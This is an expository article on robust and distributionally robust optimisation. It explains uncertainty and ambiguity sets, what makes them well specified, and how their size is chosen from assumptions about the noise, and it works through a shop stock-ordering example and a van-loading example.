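# Well-specified uncertainty sets in robust decision-making

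## Robust decisions and the sets behind them

Robust decision-making is a family of methods for choosing when something that affects the outcome is uncertain. The decision-maker defines an uncertainty set, which contains the possibilities worth guarding against, finds the worst result each available decision could bring across that set, and chooses the decision whose worst result is least bad. The set may contain values, such as every level of demand between 80 and 120 units, or probability distributions. Engineers, operations researchers, statisticians and economists use versions of this approach, and much of its appeal is the guarantee that the cost will not exceed a stated figure. Every such guarantee has conditions, most often that the set contains the true value or distribution, and a set that meets them is well specified.

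### From a best guess to a worst case

Ordinary optimisation picks a decision x from a set X of allowed decisions to make a cost as small as possible. This is harder when the cost also depends on a quantity u that nobody will know until after the choice, such as next month's demand or the return on a share. The easiest approach is to replace u with a single best estimate, called the nominal model, and solve the problem as if the estimate were exact. The resulting decision is called the nominal solution. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, is more careful. It treats u as random, with a known probability distribution, and minimises the average cost. However, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains that planners seldom know the distribution precisely, and the answer can be sensitive to mistakes in it.

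Robust optimisation drops the probabilities. The planner names an uncertainty set U and solves

min over x in X of ( max over u in U of cost(x, u) ).

For a given decision, the inner maximization finds the u in U that gives the highest cost. The outer minimization chooses the decision for which this worst-case cost is lowest. The worst-case cost of the chosen decision is called the robust bound. If the true u is in U, the decision's true cost cannot exceed this bound, because the bound is the largest cost over all of U. Where the uncertainty affects a constraint instead of the cost (a beam must carry its load, a plan must stay within capacity), the robust decision has to satisfy the constraint for every u in U.

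For example, a shop must order stock before it knows demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit short costs 4. The best estimate of demand is 100, so the nominal order is 100. If the owner takes the interval from 80 to 120 as the uncertainty set, the worst case for any order q in that interval is at one of its ends, because the cost rises as demand moves away from the order in either direction. Demand of 80 costs q − 80, and demand of 120 costs 4 × (120 − q). Ordering more raises the first cost and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. The robust order is therefore 112, and the robust bound, which is the cost at either end, is 32.

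The nominal order of 100 would cost 80 if demand came in at 120, so the robust order cuts the worst-case cost by more than half. But the robust order costs 12 when demand is exactly 100, while the nominal order would cost nothing. Giving up ordinary performance for protection in the worst case is called conservatism, and it is the usual complaint against robust methods.

### Sets of probability distributions

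One answer to the complaint is to put some probability back. In distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, the members of the uncertainty set are probability distributions, and such a set has its own name, the ambiguity set. The planner solves

min over x in X of ( max over P in the ambiguity set of the expected cost of x under P ).

The useful ambiguity sets lie between two extremes. If the set holds a single distribution, the problem reduces to stochastic programming. If it holds every distribution on U, the worst of them puts all its weight on the most harmful value, and the problem reduces to the robust one.

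Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a stock-ordering problem in which the planner knows only the mean and variance of demand. His ambiguity set held every distribution with those two moments. Such a set is easy to state, but very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set always includes some that ample data would rule out. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, note that the worst distribution in Scarf's problem puts all its weight on two levels of demand. They also cite earlier work in which the resulting order did badly in more likely conditions.

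The alternative is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance (the radius) of a nominal distribution, usually the one observed in past data. Which distributions it contains depends on how the planner measures distance. Suppose the shop's records show demand of 80 in a quarter of months, 100 in half and 120 in the rest.

A divergence compares two distributions outcome by outcome, through the ratio of the probabilities they assign, and adds up the discrepancies. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A ball around the shop's records under this divergence contains distributions in which a demand of 120 is more likely and 80 less likely. It contains none in which 130 is possible, because 130 has zero probability in the records. Since the ball only reweights recorded outcomes, the worst expected cost of ordering 112 never exceeds 32, however large the radius,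 because none of the three recorded levels costs more than that. Some other divergences allow new outcomes, but they depend only on how much probability is shifted, so a demand of 140 counts as no more remote than a demand of 1,000.

A Wasserstein ball limits how much probability can move and how far. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Moving the quarter of probability at 120 up to 140 takes 0.25 × 20 = 5, while moving it to 1,000 takes 220, so a ball of radius 5 includes the first change but not the second. Under the distribution in the records, an order of 112 has an expected cost of 22. The worst distribution in the ball raises that to 42, because each unit of effort spent moving probability further above the order quantity adds 4.

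Gao and Kleywegt use photographs to show why the choice of distance measure matters. They summarise each picture by its histogram of grey levels. The observed picture is a washed-out version of the true one, and a third picture is too dark to show much detail. Under the Kullback–Leibler measure, the true picture is further from the observed one (5.05) than the dark picture is (2.33), so any ball around the observed picture that contains the true one also contains the dark one, and the planner has to guard against it. The Wasserstein measure reverses the order, with the true picture at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0. The example favours the Wasserstein measure because a poor camera shifts grey levels by small steps. The argument is much weaker where outcomes have no natural distance between them, as with brands or diagnoses.

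*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes for the radius of a Wasserstein ball. At radius zero, the ball contains only the empirical distribution. Once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible outcomes, the problem becomes classical robust optimisation. If the shop's demand must lie between 80 and 120, a radius of 40 again gives the order of 112 and the bound of 32. Moment sets, divergence balls and Wasserstein balls remain the standard choices, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) builds its methods on all three.

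### Where worst-case choice comes from

Choosing by the worst case is older than any of these techniques. The statistician Abraham Wald made it a general rule for statistical decisions in his 1950 book. The rule is called minimax when stated for costs (minimise the maximum loss) and maximin when stated for payoffs, but the two are equivalent. Wald claimed only that a minimax solution seemed, in general, reasonable when a prior distribution over the possibilities does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

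Economics provided a firmer foundation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. If a correct bet pays $100, many people would rather bet on either colour from urn A than on either colour from urn B. A set of probabilities can account for this preference, but a single probability can't, because it would have to make both red and black less likely than one half in urn B. Suppose someone thinks the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff. Either bet on urn B is then worth $30, and either bet on urn A is worth $50.

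Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if they held a set of probabilities and maximised the lowest expected utility over it. The preferences fix this set uniquely unless the person is indifferent among all options. Most of the axioms are routine, and the two most important are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Mixing can be attractive because, for example, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds.

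Kuhn and colleagues rightly cite this theory as an underpinning of DRO, but the set in the theorem describes a person's attitude, and the axioms do not require it to contain the true probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. This is closer to how an engineer uses one. On either reading, the axioms justify the worst-case rule for someone who already has a set, but they do not help in finding the set.

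### Why practitioners took it up

The method spread in engineering and operations research with little help from axioms. Allen Soyster proposed a robust form of linear programming (optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) in 1973, but the field neglected it for about two decades. A good part of the later case for it came from *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), in which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined how small errors in the data would affect the solutions to 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems.

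In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) examine one constraint of PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4, and the nominal solution meets it exactly. They had no record of the actual errors in the coefficients, so they inferred which ones were uncertain from how each number looked. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem and is exact. A coefficient such as −15.79081 probably comes from a measurement or a forecast, and is unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. If the uncertain coefficients are off by up to 0.1%, the sum can fall short by as much as 450% of the required value. With independent random errors of that size, the solution breaks the constraint half the time, and the average violation is 125%. Such small errors matter because the sum reaches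 23.4 only when very large terms almost cancel. One of those terms is about 54,000, so an error of 0.1% in it alone changes the sum by about 54.

Errors of 0.01% led the nominal solution to violate some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 problems, and by more than 100% in 6 of those. Robust solutions avoided these violations, and even with protection against errors of 0.1%, the objective value worsened by less than 1% in every problem. These results depend on assumed error sizes, and most of the 90 problems did not fail so badly, but the study shows that a nominal solution can be fragile without its user noticing.

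Robustness sometimes requires a larger sacrifice in nominal performance. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) also designed an antenna from 40 rings, choosing a weight for each ring to keep the response low outside the intended direction. The nominal design had a predicted stray response of 0.018. When they simulated 100 antennas with random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the stray response was between 97 and 536. A robust design that allowed for the maximum error in every weight at once had a predicted stray response of 0.110, which was six times the nominal figure but achievable despite the errors. A second robust design had a predicted stray response of 0.065. It used a rounded uncertainty set that excludes the corners, where all the errors take their worst values together.

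The other attraction was that robust problems can be easy to compute. For many sets, a constraint that must hold for every member can be replaced by a few constraints, even when the set has infinitely many members. If each coefficient in a linear program can vary within its own interval, the worst case is the nominal sum plus a margin for each term, and the robust problem is also a linear program. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, compared solution times for a portfolio of ten assets, where the investor trades expected return against the chance of a loss. They solved 600 robust versions in a little under ten minutes, while eight exact stochastic versions took about 5.2 hours.

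The user still has to choose the set, as Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) stress in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*. Ben-Tal and colleagues state the consequence in their founding assumptions, under which the decision-maker is responsible for what happens when, and only when, the actual data lie in the set.

Suppose the shop has ordered 112 and demand turns out to be 130. The shop is 18 units short and pays 72, more than twice the bound of 32. The guarantee has failed, but the order was still better than the nominal 100, which would have cost 120. The antenna's guarantee failed more mildly. With errors of 2%, twenty times what its set allowed for, the first robust design gave a stray response of up to 0.115, compared with the guaranteed maximum of 0.110.

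The obvious fix is to widen the set. With an interval from 60 to 140, balancing the two ends as before gives an order of 124 and a bound of 64. Demand of 130 now costs 24, which is within the bound. But the bound has doubled, and so has the cost of an ordinary month with demand of 100, from 12 to 24. Demand of 150 would still push the cost above the bound. The optimisation computes the bound exactly for either interval, but it doesn't test the interval itself, so believing the bound requires separate grounds for believing that demand will stay within the set.

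## What a well-specified set is

If demand does stay within the set, the robust bound follows in one line. Let x* be the chosen decision, U the uncertainty set and u₀ the true value. When u₀ is in U,

cost(x*, u₀) ≤ max over u in U of cost(x*, u) = robust bound.

The same argument works for an ambiguity set if the true distribution replaces u₀ and expected cost replaces cost. The proof does not depend on the set's shape or centre, or on how the planner chose the set. For Wasserstein balls, Guo (2026) points out in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* that any predicted distribution can replace past data as the centre, provided the radius is large enough for the ball to include the true distribution.

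### Random data and regret

A set built from data is random, because another sample would have produced another set. The truth stays fixed, and some samples lead to sets that miss it. Suppose the method has coverage of at least 1−β. The bound is valid whenever the set contains the truth, so

probability that the bound is valid ≥ probability that the set contains the truth ≥ 1−β.

With β = 0.05, if many planners each drew their own sample from the same source and used this method, we would expect at least 95% of them to get a valid bound. A planner cannot tell from their own sample whether their bound is valid.

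*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) states the argument for all decisions at once. This matters because the planner chooses after seeing the data, and the decision that looks lowest-cost is often one whose cost the data understate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bound that holds with 95% probability for each decision separately can therefore fail more than 5% of the time for the chosen decision. A set that contains the truth avoids this problem because it gives a valid bound for whichever decision the planner picks.

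A limit on cost leaves open whether another decision would have been much cheaper. For a Wasserstein ball that contains the truth, Guo also proves a limit on regret, which is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one:

regret ≤ 2 × L × r.

Here r is the radius and L is the Lipschitz constant, which means that moving the outcome by one unit changes the cost of any decision by at most L. In the shop L is 4, the cost of each unit short. The factor of 2 arises because every distribution in the ball, including the true one, is within r of the centre, so any member is within 2r of the true distribution. Expected cost changes by at most L per unit of Wasserstein distance, so the worst-case cost of the truly best decision is at most 2Lr above its true cost. The robust decision has the lowest worst-case cost, and its true cost is no higher than its worst-case cost, so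 its true cost is at most 2Lr above that of the truly best decision.

For the ball of radius 5 around the shop's records, the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost is 120, and the robust bound on cost is 40. If demand in the busiest quarter of months is really 140 instead of the recorded 120, the true distribution is on the edge of the ball, and an order of 120 costs 40 on average, which equals the bound. The best order would have been 140, at an average cost of 35, so the regret is 5, far below the theorem's regret bound of 40. A larger radius makes the ball more likely to contain the true distribution but raises both bounds.

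### Which truth the set contains

"The truth" can mean several things in these proofs, and the guarantee changes with the meaning.

On the strictest reading, a well-specified set contains every value that will ever occur. If demand can never leave the interval from 80 to 120, an order of 112 never costs more than 32. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) concludes that probabilistic guarantees are insufficient for hard constraints, which the planner may not break even once, and that the set must cover the whole support, meaning every possible value. A bounded set cannot do this for a normally distributed quantity, which has no largest or smallest possible value.

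A softer requirement is that the set contains most realised values. If demand falls within the interval in 95% of months, the cost stays within the bound in at least 95% of months, but has no guaranteed limit in the others. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) expresses this as a guarantee about value at risk. At the 95% level, a decision's value at risk is the best result it matches or beats with 95% probability. The notes prove that a planner maximising this figure can do equally well by maximising the worst result over a suitable set. For any decision, the outcomes in which it does at least as well as its value at risk have a combined probability of at least 95%. They therefore form a set with the required coverage, and the worst result over that set is no lower than the value at risk. Other sets with the same coverage also give valid guarantees, though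 often weaker ones.

Some uncertain quantities do not vary. Gorissen and colleagues distinguish data that are random by nature from data that are uncertain because of errors, such as measurement errors. A measured coefficient like the ones in PILOT4 may be a fixed number that somebody recorded imperfectly. A coverage of 95% then describes how often the measuring method produces an interval that contains the true value. It does not mean that the interval will be wrong on one day in twenty, because an interval that misses a fixed number misses it every time someone uses the plan.

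In distributionally robust optimisation, the uncertainty set is a set of probability distributions. If it contains the true distribution, the bound holds for the average cost, but individual months can still cost much more. In the example with the ball of radius 5, the ball contains the true distribution and the average cost of 40 is within the bound, yet every month with demand of 140 costs 80.

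### Guarantees that do not need containment

Containment is sufficient for a valid bound but not necessary. Suppose the shop orders 112 every day based on the interval from 80 to 120, and demand is 100 on 95% of days and 130 on the other 5%. The order costs 12 on an ordinary day and 72 on a busy one, so the average cost is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 72 = 15. The bound of 32 holds for the average cost, even though 130 is outside the interval.

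A planner who only wants a valid bound can therefore set a weaker condition, that the bound holds for the decision actually taken. Guo compares the smallest radius that meets this condition with a given probability to the smallest radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with the same probability. The first is never larger, because containment always implies a valid bound. However, the first radius depends on the cost function and the list of available decisions, so the shop's owner has to recalculate it if costs change. A ball that contains the true distribution still gives a valid bound for any problem that depends on the same demand.

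In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) say that a good set for an uncertain constraint must ensure that any decision satisfying the constraint for every member of the set also satisfies it in reality with probability at least 1−ε. The set does not have to contain a share 1−ε of the outcomes, a requirement that would often be far stricter than the guarantee needs.

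A decision can satisfy a constraint much more often than its uncertainty set contains the outcome. Gorissen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear constraint affected by ten independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and variance 1. A sphere that contains half of all outcomes has a radius of about 3.06, and a decision protected over that sphere satisfies the constraint about 99.9% of the time. (Their figure is higher because they omit a square root.) The constraint depends on only one weighted sum of the errors, so most outcomes outside the sphere still satisfy it. A radius of 1.64 is enough to satisfy the constraint 95% of the time, though a sphere of that size contains only about 1.2% of outcomes. Even a set containing only the point zero, which has zero probability of containing the outcome, gives a decision that satisfies the constraint half the time. Similarly, Lam constructs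 ambiguity sets, which are sets of distributions, that can have zero coverage and still give valid bounds.

Another condition concerns the decision instead of its cost. It requires the set to contain at least one distribution for which the truly best decision is optimal, even if that distribution differs from the truth in every other respect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that picks the smallest radius for which the ball meets this condition with a stated probability. In the shop, being short costs four times as much as having stock left over, so the best order is the level that demand stays at or below 80% of the time. Any two distributions that agree on this level lead to the same order. If true demand varies smoothly and its 80% level happens to be 120, the shop's records already give the right order, and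 a ball of radius zero meets the condition. But this does not limit the cost, since true demand in the busiest months could be much higher than the records suggest.

Finally, a set can represent what the decision-maker knows or cannot rule out. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) defines an ambiguity set as the distributions compatible with what is known about the true one. If that information is correct, the set contains the true distribution. But an owner may be certain that average demand is 100 when it is 110. A set built on that belief represents the owner's view accurately but excludes the true distribution, so the proof of the cost bound no longer applies.

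### What containment leaves open

A set can contain the truth and still give a bound far above the true cost. Kuhn and colleagues note that an ambiguity set defined by moments, such as the mean and variance, has this weakness even when the planner knows the true distribution exactly. Suppose the shop's records match the true distribution, with a mean of 100 and a variance of 200. The best order is 120, at an average cost of 20. If the owner guards against every distribution with that mean and variance, the robust order is about 110.6, with a bound of 28.3 and a true average cost of 22.3. More data would not bring the bound closer to the true cost, because the moments are already correct.

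Sets built from data can also be loose because they allow for errors in all the probabilities together, even when only a single number, the expected cost, matters. Lam found this in a stock-ordering simulation with 30 observations of demand. He sized a divergence ball to contain the true distribution with a probability of about 95%, and computed the lowest and highest expected cost over the ball for one fixed order. Over 1,000 repetitions, the true expected cost fell within this range in 99.6% of cases when demand had five possible levels, and in every case when it had ten or more, so the range was wider than it needed to be.

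Containing the truth also doesn't guarantee good average results. In a stock-ordering experiment with 25,000 test problems, Guo compared a ball centred on past data with one centred on a predicted distribution. The first contained the truth in 91.1% of problems and had an average regret of 0.68. The second, with a radius calibrated for 95% coverage, contained it in 95.5% but had an average regret of 1.22. The higher coverage made the bound more reliable, but the difference in regret came from the centres. In this problem, changing the radius adds the same amount to every order's worst-case cost, so it doesn't change which order is chosen.

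Coverage on average also does not protect each subgroup. Suppose that the 5% of days with demand of 130 are the market days. The interval from 80 to 120 then covers demand on 95% of all days but on none of the market days. A planner would prefer the same coverage in every recognisable situation, but *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) notes that this is generally impossible to guarantee when the true distribution is unknown, and uses coverage on average instead. In Guo's experiment, the calibrated ball's 95.5% coverage was an average over 25 combinations of demand pattern and sample size, and coverage in individual combinations ranged from 84.4% to 98.3%.

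### Containment when every model is a simplification

Many statisticians would say that no model is exactly true, which makes it unclear what a set of models could contain. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) begin *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* with two well-known statements of this view. George Box wrote in 1976 that, since all models are wrong, a scientist should look for "what is importantly wrong". David Cox wrote in 1995 that the word "model" implies simplification and that it is absurd to expect a few formulas to describe a complex system exactly, but he considered idealised models a vital part of science. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues compare the correct model to the phoenix in an opera libretto, which everyone says exists but nobody can locate. Decision theorists often follow Wald in assuming that the correct model is among those the decision-maker has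 listed. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues drop this assumption and develop preferences that allow for the correct model to be outside the list.

How much the objection matters depends on what the set is supposed to contain. It hardly affects a set of possible values for something observable, such as next month's demand, because whether demand turns out to be between 80 and 120 does not depend on any model. It matters more for a parameter that has meaning only within a formula. If sales do not fall in a straight line as the price rises, there is no true slope for an interval to contain, although some slope will fit the data best.

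Whether a set of distributions can contain the true one depends on how varied its members are. A set made up only of normal distributions cannot contain the true distribution of demand, because demand comes in whole units and is never negative. A Wasserstein ball around one of those normal distributions includes distributions of many other shapes, so it can contain the true distribution even if its centre is wrong in Box's sense. However, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, observe that a planner with a wrong model has to enlarge the set until it includes the process that generates the data, which makes the resulting decisions overly conservative. Enlarging the set does not always help. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a sample has zero probability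 of containing a continuous true distribution, because every member of the ball puts some probability on the exact values in the sample.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, proposes that a planner may calculate a decision as if a simple model were correct, but should then evaluate that way of deciding in every state of the world believed feasible, including those the model leaves out. This separation is sensible and requires much less of the model. However, the larger set of states must still contain the actual one, and the evaluation can mislead if the actual state is one that nobody thought feasible.

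Even a very broad ambiguity set usually rests on the assumption that future outcomes will follow the same distribution as the data. Blanchet and colleagues point out that when conditions may change after the data were collected, the right radius depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept as well as on statistical considerations.

Fang and colleagues in effect make Box's "importantly wrong" precise. The robust problem depends on a distribution only through the expected costs of the available decisions, so an error in the distribution that leaves those costs unchanged is harmless. Their ambiguity set contains the distributions under which no available decision has an expected cost more than ε above its average in the data, with a cap on how spread out the distributions can be. The true distribution belongs to this set even if the data are wrong about the shape of demand, as long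 as they do not understate the expected cost of any decision by more than ε and true demand respects the cap. The planner still has to choose ε, which requires some knowledge of how large the errors could be.

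## Choosing the size of a set from assumptions about the noise

We can decide how large the errors could be by assuming that each one is bounded, averages zero and is independent of the others. Researchers in robust optimisation used such assumptions to derive formulas that link the size of a set to the probability that a constraint will hold.

### Three sets for one constraint

Suppose the shop's van is allowed to carry up to 2,000 kg and the owner loads it with 100 crates. The weight on each crate's label can be wrong by up to 1 kg. The owner has to decide how much slack to leave, meaning how far below 2,000 kg to keep the labelled total.

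In general, a constraint contains L errors z₁, …, z_L, each between −1 and 1. Error j changes the constraint by w_j × z_j, where the weight w_j depends on the decision. In the van example, every weight is 1 and L is 100. A robust decision leaves slack equal to the largest value that w₁z₁ + … + w_Lz_L can take over the uncertainty set.

The simplest set is the box, which contains every combination of errors within their limits. In the worst case, every error takes its most harmful value, so the slack is the sum of the |w_j|, which is 100 kg for the van. The constraint then never fails, but it is very unlikely that all 100 labels understate the weight by a full kilogram.

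Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proposed ellipsoids instead. When the errors are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, an ellipsoid becomes a ball of error combinations with z₁² + … + z_L² ≤ Ω². The slack is Ω × W, where W = √(w₁² + … + w_L²). The ball leaves out combinations in which many errors are large at once, on the grounds that they are too unlikely to guard against.

Bertsimas and Sim proposed the budgeted set in 2004. It keeps the limit on each error and adds a limit Γ, the budget, on the sum of the errors' absolute values. If Γ is a whole number, the slack is the sum of the Γ largest |w_j|, as if at most Γ labels could be wrong by the full amount. Budgeted sets remain popular. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) fits them to lists of cost scenarios.

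The planner can choose Ω or Γ to achieve a desired probability if the errors are bounded between −1 and 1, have mean zero and are independent. For any distribution that meets these conditions,

- with a ball of radius Ω, the constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2);
- with a budget of Γ, it fails with probability at most exp(−Γ²/(2L)).

If the owner accepts a 1% chance of overloading the van, the first formula gives Ω = √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03, and the second gives Γ of about 30.3. Either way, the slack is about 30 kg (3.03 × √100 for the ball and 30.3 × 1 for the budget). The owner can load 1,970 kg by the labels, compared with 1,900 kg under the box.

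### Why the bounds hold

Let S be the sum w₁z₁ + … + w_Lz_L and t the slack, so that the constraint fails when S > t. For any positive number s, e^(sS) is greater than e^(st) whenever S is greater than t. Since e^(sS) is never negative, its average must be at least e^(st) times the probability of failure. In other words,

P(S > t) ≤ (average of e^(sS)) / e^(st).

Independence makes the average of e^(sS) equal to the product of the averages for the separate errors. For one error with mean zero and limits of −1 and 1, the average of e^(s·w·z) is largest when the error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and even then it is at most e^(s²w²/2). Multiplying these limits together gives e^(s²W²/2) for the whole sum. The choice s = t/W² makes the bound as small as possible:

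P(S > t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2W²)).

A ball provides slack of t = Ω × W. Substituting this gives exp(−Ω²/2), which does not depend on the number of errors. With equal weights, the box's slack grows in proportion to L, but W grows only with the square root of L, because independent errors partly cancel.

The budget's bound follows from the ball's. Let c be the smallest of the Γ largest weights, ignoring signs. The slack is the total amount by which the larger weights exceed c, plus Γ × c. The first part covers those excesses, because no error is larger than 1. In the sum that remains, no weight is larger than c, so the W of that sum is at most √L × c. The remaining slack of Γ × c is therefore at least Γ/√L times that W, so it protects at least as well as a ball of radius Γ/√L.

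Because the bounds cover every distribution that meets the conditions, they are cautious for most of them. If each label is equally likely to be exactly 1 kg too high or 1 kg too low, the van is overloaded about 0.09% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 kg, the van is overloaded less than once in ten million loads.

The stronger the assumptions about the errors, the less slack the planner needs. Gorissen and colleagues note that when the planner knows only the limits of the errors, no set smaller than the box gives any probability guarantee. The table lists the slack that the standard bounds require for the van.

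| Assumptions about the 100 errors | Slack for at most 1% failure |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 100 kg |
| Mean zero, variance at most 1, uncorrelated | 99.5 kg |
| Between −1 and 1, mean zero, independent | 30.3 kg |
| As above, and also symmetric with a single peak at zero | 17.5 kg |

The second row uses a bound of 1/(1 + Δ²) for a set of radius Δ, which Bertsimas and colleagues report in their survey for planners who know only means and covariances. This bound saves almost nothing compared with the box, because pairwise uncorrelated errors can still all be +1 together in nearly 1% of loads. Most of the saving comes from assuming full independence, which rules this out.

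### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim called the loss in performance the price of robustness, and measured it in their 2004 paper of that name. In one experiment, they chose from 200 items to maximise total value without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000, when each item's weight could be off by 10%. The best value without protection was 5,592. Full protection with the box reduced it by 5.5%, to 5,283. A budget of 36.8 limited the chance of exceeding the weight limit to 0.57% and reduced the value by only 1.54%. (That probability comes from a sharper bound in the same paper. The simple formula gives 3.4%.)

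The difference between sets can be much larger. In *Robust Counterpart Approximations of Scalar Chance Constraints* (2009), a chapter of their book, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski consider an investor with 200 assets. One is a bank account that pays 5%. The other 199 have independent returns with higher averages. The riskiest has an expected profit of 35%, but its return can range from a 30% loss to a 100% gain. The investor wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with at least 99.5% probability.

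In the worst case the box allows, every risky asset does worse than the bank account, so the robust choice is to leave all the money in the bank for a profit of 5%. Intersecting the box with a ball of radius 3.255 gives a diversified portfolio with a guaranteed profit of 12.0%. A budget of 45.9 gives the same probability guarantee and a profit of 10.1%.

They then simulated a million outcomes in which each return took either the lowest or the highest value in its range, with equal probability. The risk of missing the promised profit was about a tenth of the permitted 0.5% for the first portfolio and a fiftieth for the second, which suggested that the sets could be smaller. With a radius of 2.589, the promised profit rose to 14.7% and the simulated risk was 0.47%. With a budget of 30.3, the profit was 13.95% and the risk 0.42%. Shrinking the sets in this way recovers much of the lost profit,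 but the 0.5% limit is then checked only for the simulated distribution, whereas the original bound covered every distribution that met the conditions.

For the same guarantee, the budgeted set is more conservative than the ball, but it is easier to compute with. A linear program with budgeted sets is still a linear program, while a ball leads to a harder problem with quadratic terms. For problems with yes-or-no decisions and uncertain costs, Bertsimas and colleagues describe a result that the robust version with a budgeted set requires solving the ordinary problem at most n + 1 times, where n is the number of decisions.

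The extra conservatism can also help when the noise model is wrong. In the same survey's ten-asset portfolio comparison, the budgeted portfolios were usually too cautious when future returns followed the historical data exactly. But when the researchers randomly changed each return by up to 2%, the budgeted portfolios' results barely changed, while the ellipsoidal portfolios' results got substantially worse.

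### The shape behind the guarantee

If every label is wrong by exactly 1 kg, the squared errors always sum to 100, so the error vector has length 10 and never falls within the ball, whose radius is 3.03. It never falls within the budgeted set either, because the absolute errors sum to 100 and the budget is 30.3. Both sets have zero coverage, yet the van stays within its limit at least 99% of the time. Ben-Tal and colleagues use errors of this kind to argue that a set's protection cannot come from containing nearly all the outcomes.

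The constraint depends only on the weighted sum of the errors, as in the sphere example from Gorissen and colleagues. The ball therefore has to extend far enough only in the direction where the errors all add up, and a large total is rare in that direction.

Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, turned this into a general rule. They define the robust complexity ρ of a set as the distance it extends in the direction where it extends least. This equals the radius of the largest ball, centred on the nominal value, that fits inside the set. For independent errors with mean zero that are bounded by 1, or are normal with variance 1, the probability of failure is at most

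exp(−ρ²/2).

For a ball, ρ is the radius Ω. The largest ball that fits within the limit on the sum of absolute errors has radius Γ/√L, which gives the bound for the budgeted set. The box limits do not weaken this bound if the errors are in fact bounded by 1. Unlike Bertsimas and Sim's original theorem, the result does not require each error to be symmetric around zero. It also extends to constraints that are concave in the uncertain quantities.

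A planner can tighten the bound after choosing a decision, because the slack and the weights are then known. If the crates' labels add up to 1,950 kg, the slack is 50 kg and the formula exp(−t²/(2W²)) gives a failure probability of less than four in a million. The original 1% bound applied to any load that satisfied the robust constraint.

The rule also lets a modeler choose a set for speed and still know its guarantee. In an experiment with 10 possible facilities and 50 customers, Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet compared the budgeted set with a similar one, made by adding a small box to a set that limits total absolute error. The similar set reduced the typical solution time from 4.8 seconds to 0.014 seconds, but for the same guaranteed probability, plans based on the budgeted set had a worst-case cost nearly 10% lower.

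These probabilities apply to one constraint at a time. If the shop runs ten vans, each with a 1% chance of being overloaded, the chance that at least one is overloaded could be as high as 10%. Adding up the bounds never understates the overall risk, but it often overstates it. In the facility experiment, the total for ten capacity constraints exceeded 1 when the budget was small, so it was uninformative. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* recommends giving each constraint its own set, with a size that reflects how serious a violation would be.

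### When the errors move together

Suppose the supplier weighed all 100 crates on the same faulty scale, which reads either 1 kg too low for every crate or 1 kg too high for every crate, with equal probability. Each label error is still between −1 and 1 kg and has mean zero. But the errors now add up to either +100 or −100 kg, so a van with 30 kg of slack is overloaded by 70 kg half the time. The set is misspecified because its radius of 3.03 was right for independent errors, and these errors are not independent.

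Weaker dependence can also make the slack too small. If the errors are normal with variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum rises from 10 to 33. A slack of 30 kg then fails about 18% of the time. Correlations this small are easy to miss in data, and many uncertain quantities share a cause. The investor's 12% depended on the 199 returns being independent, but real share prices often fall together.

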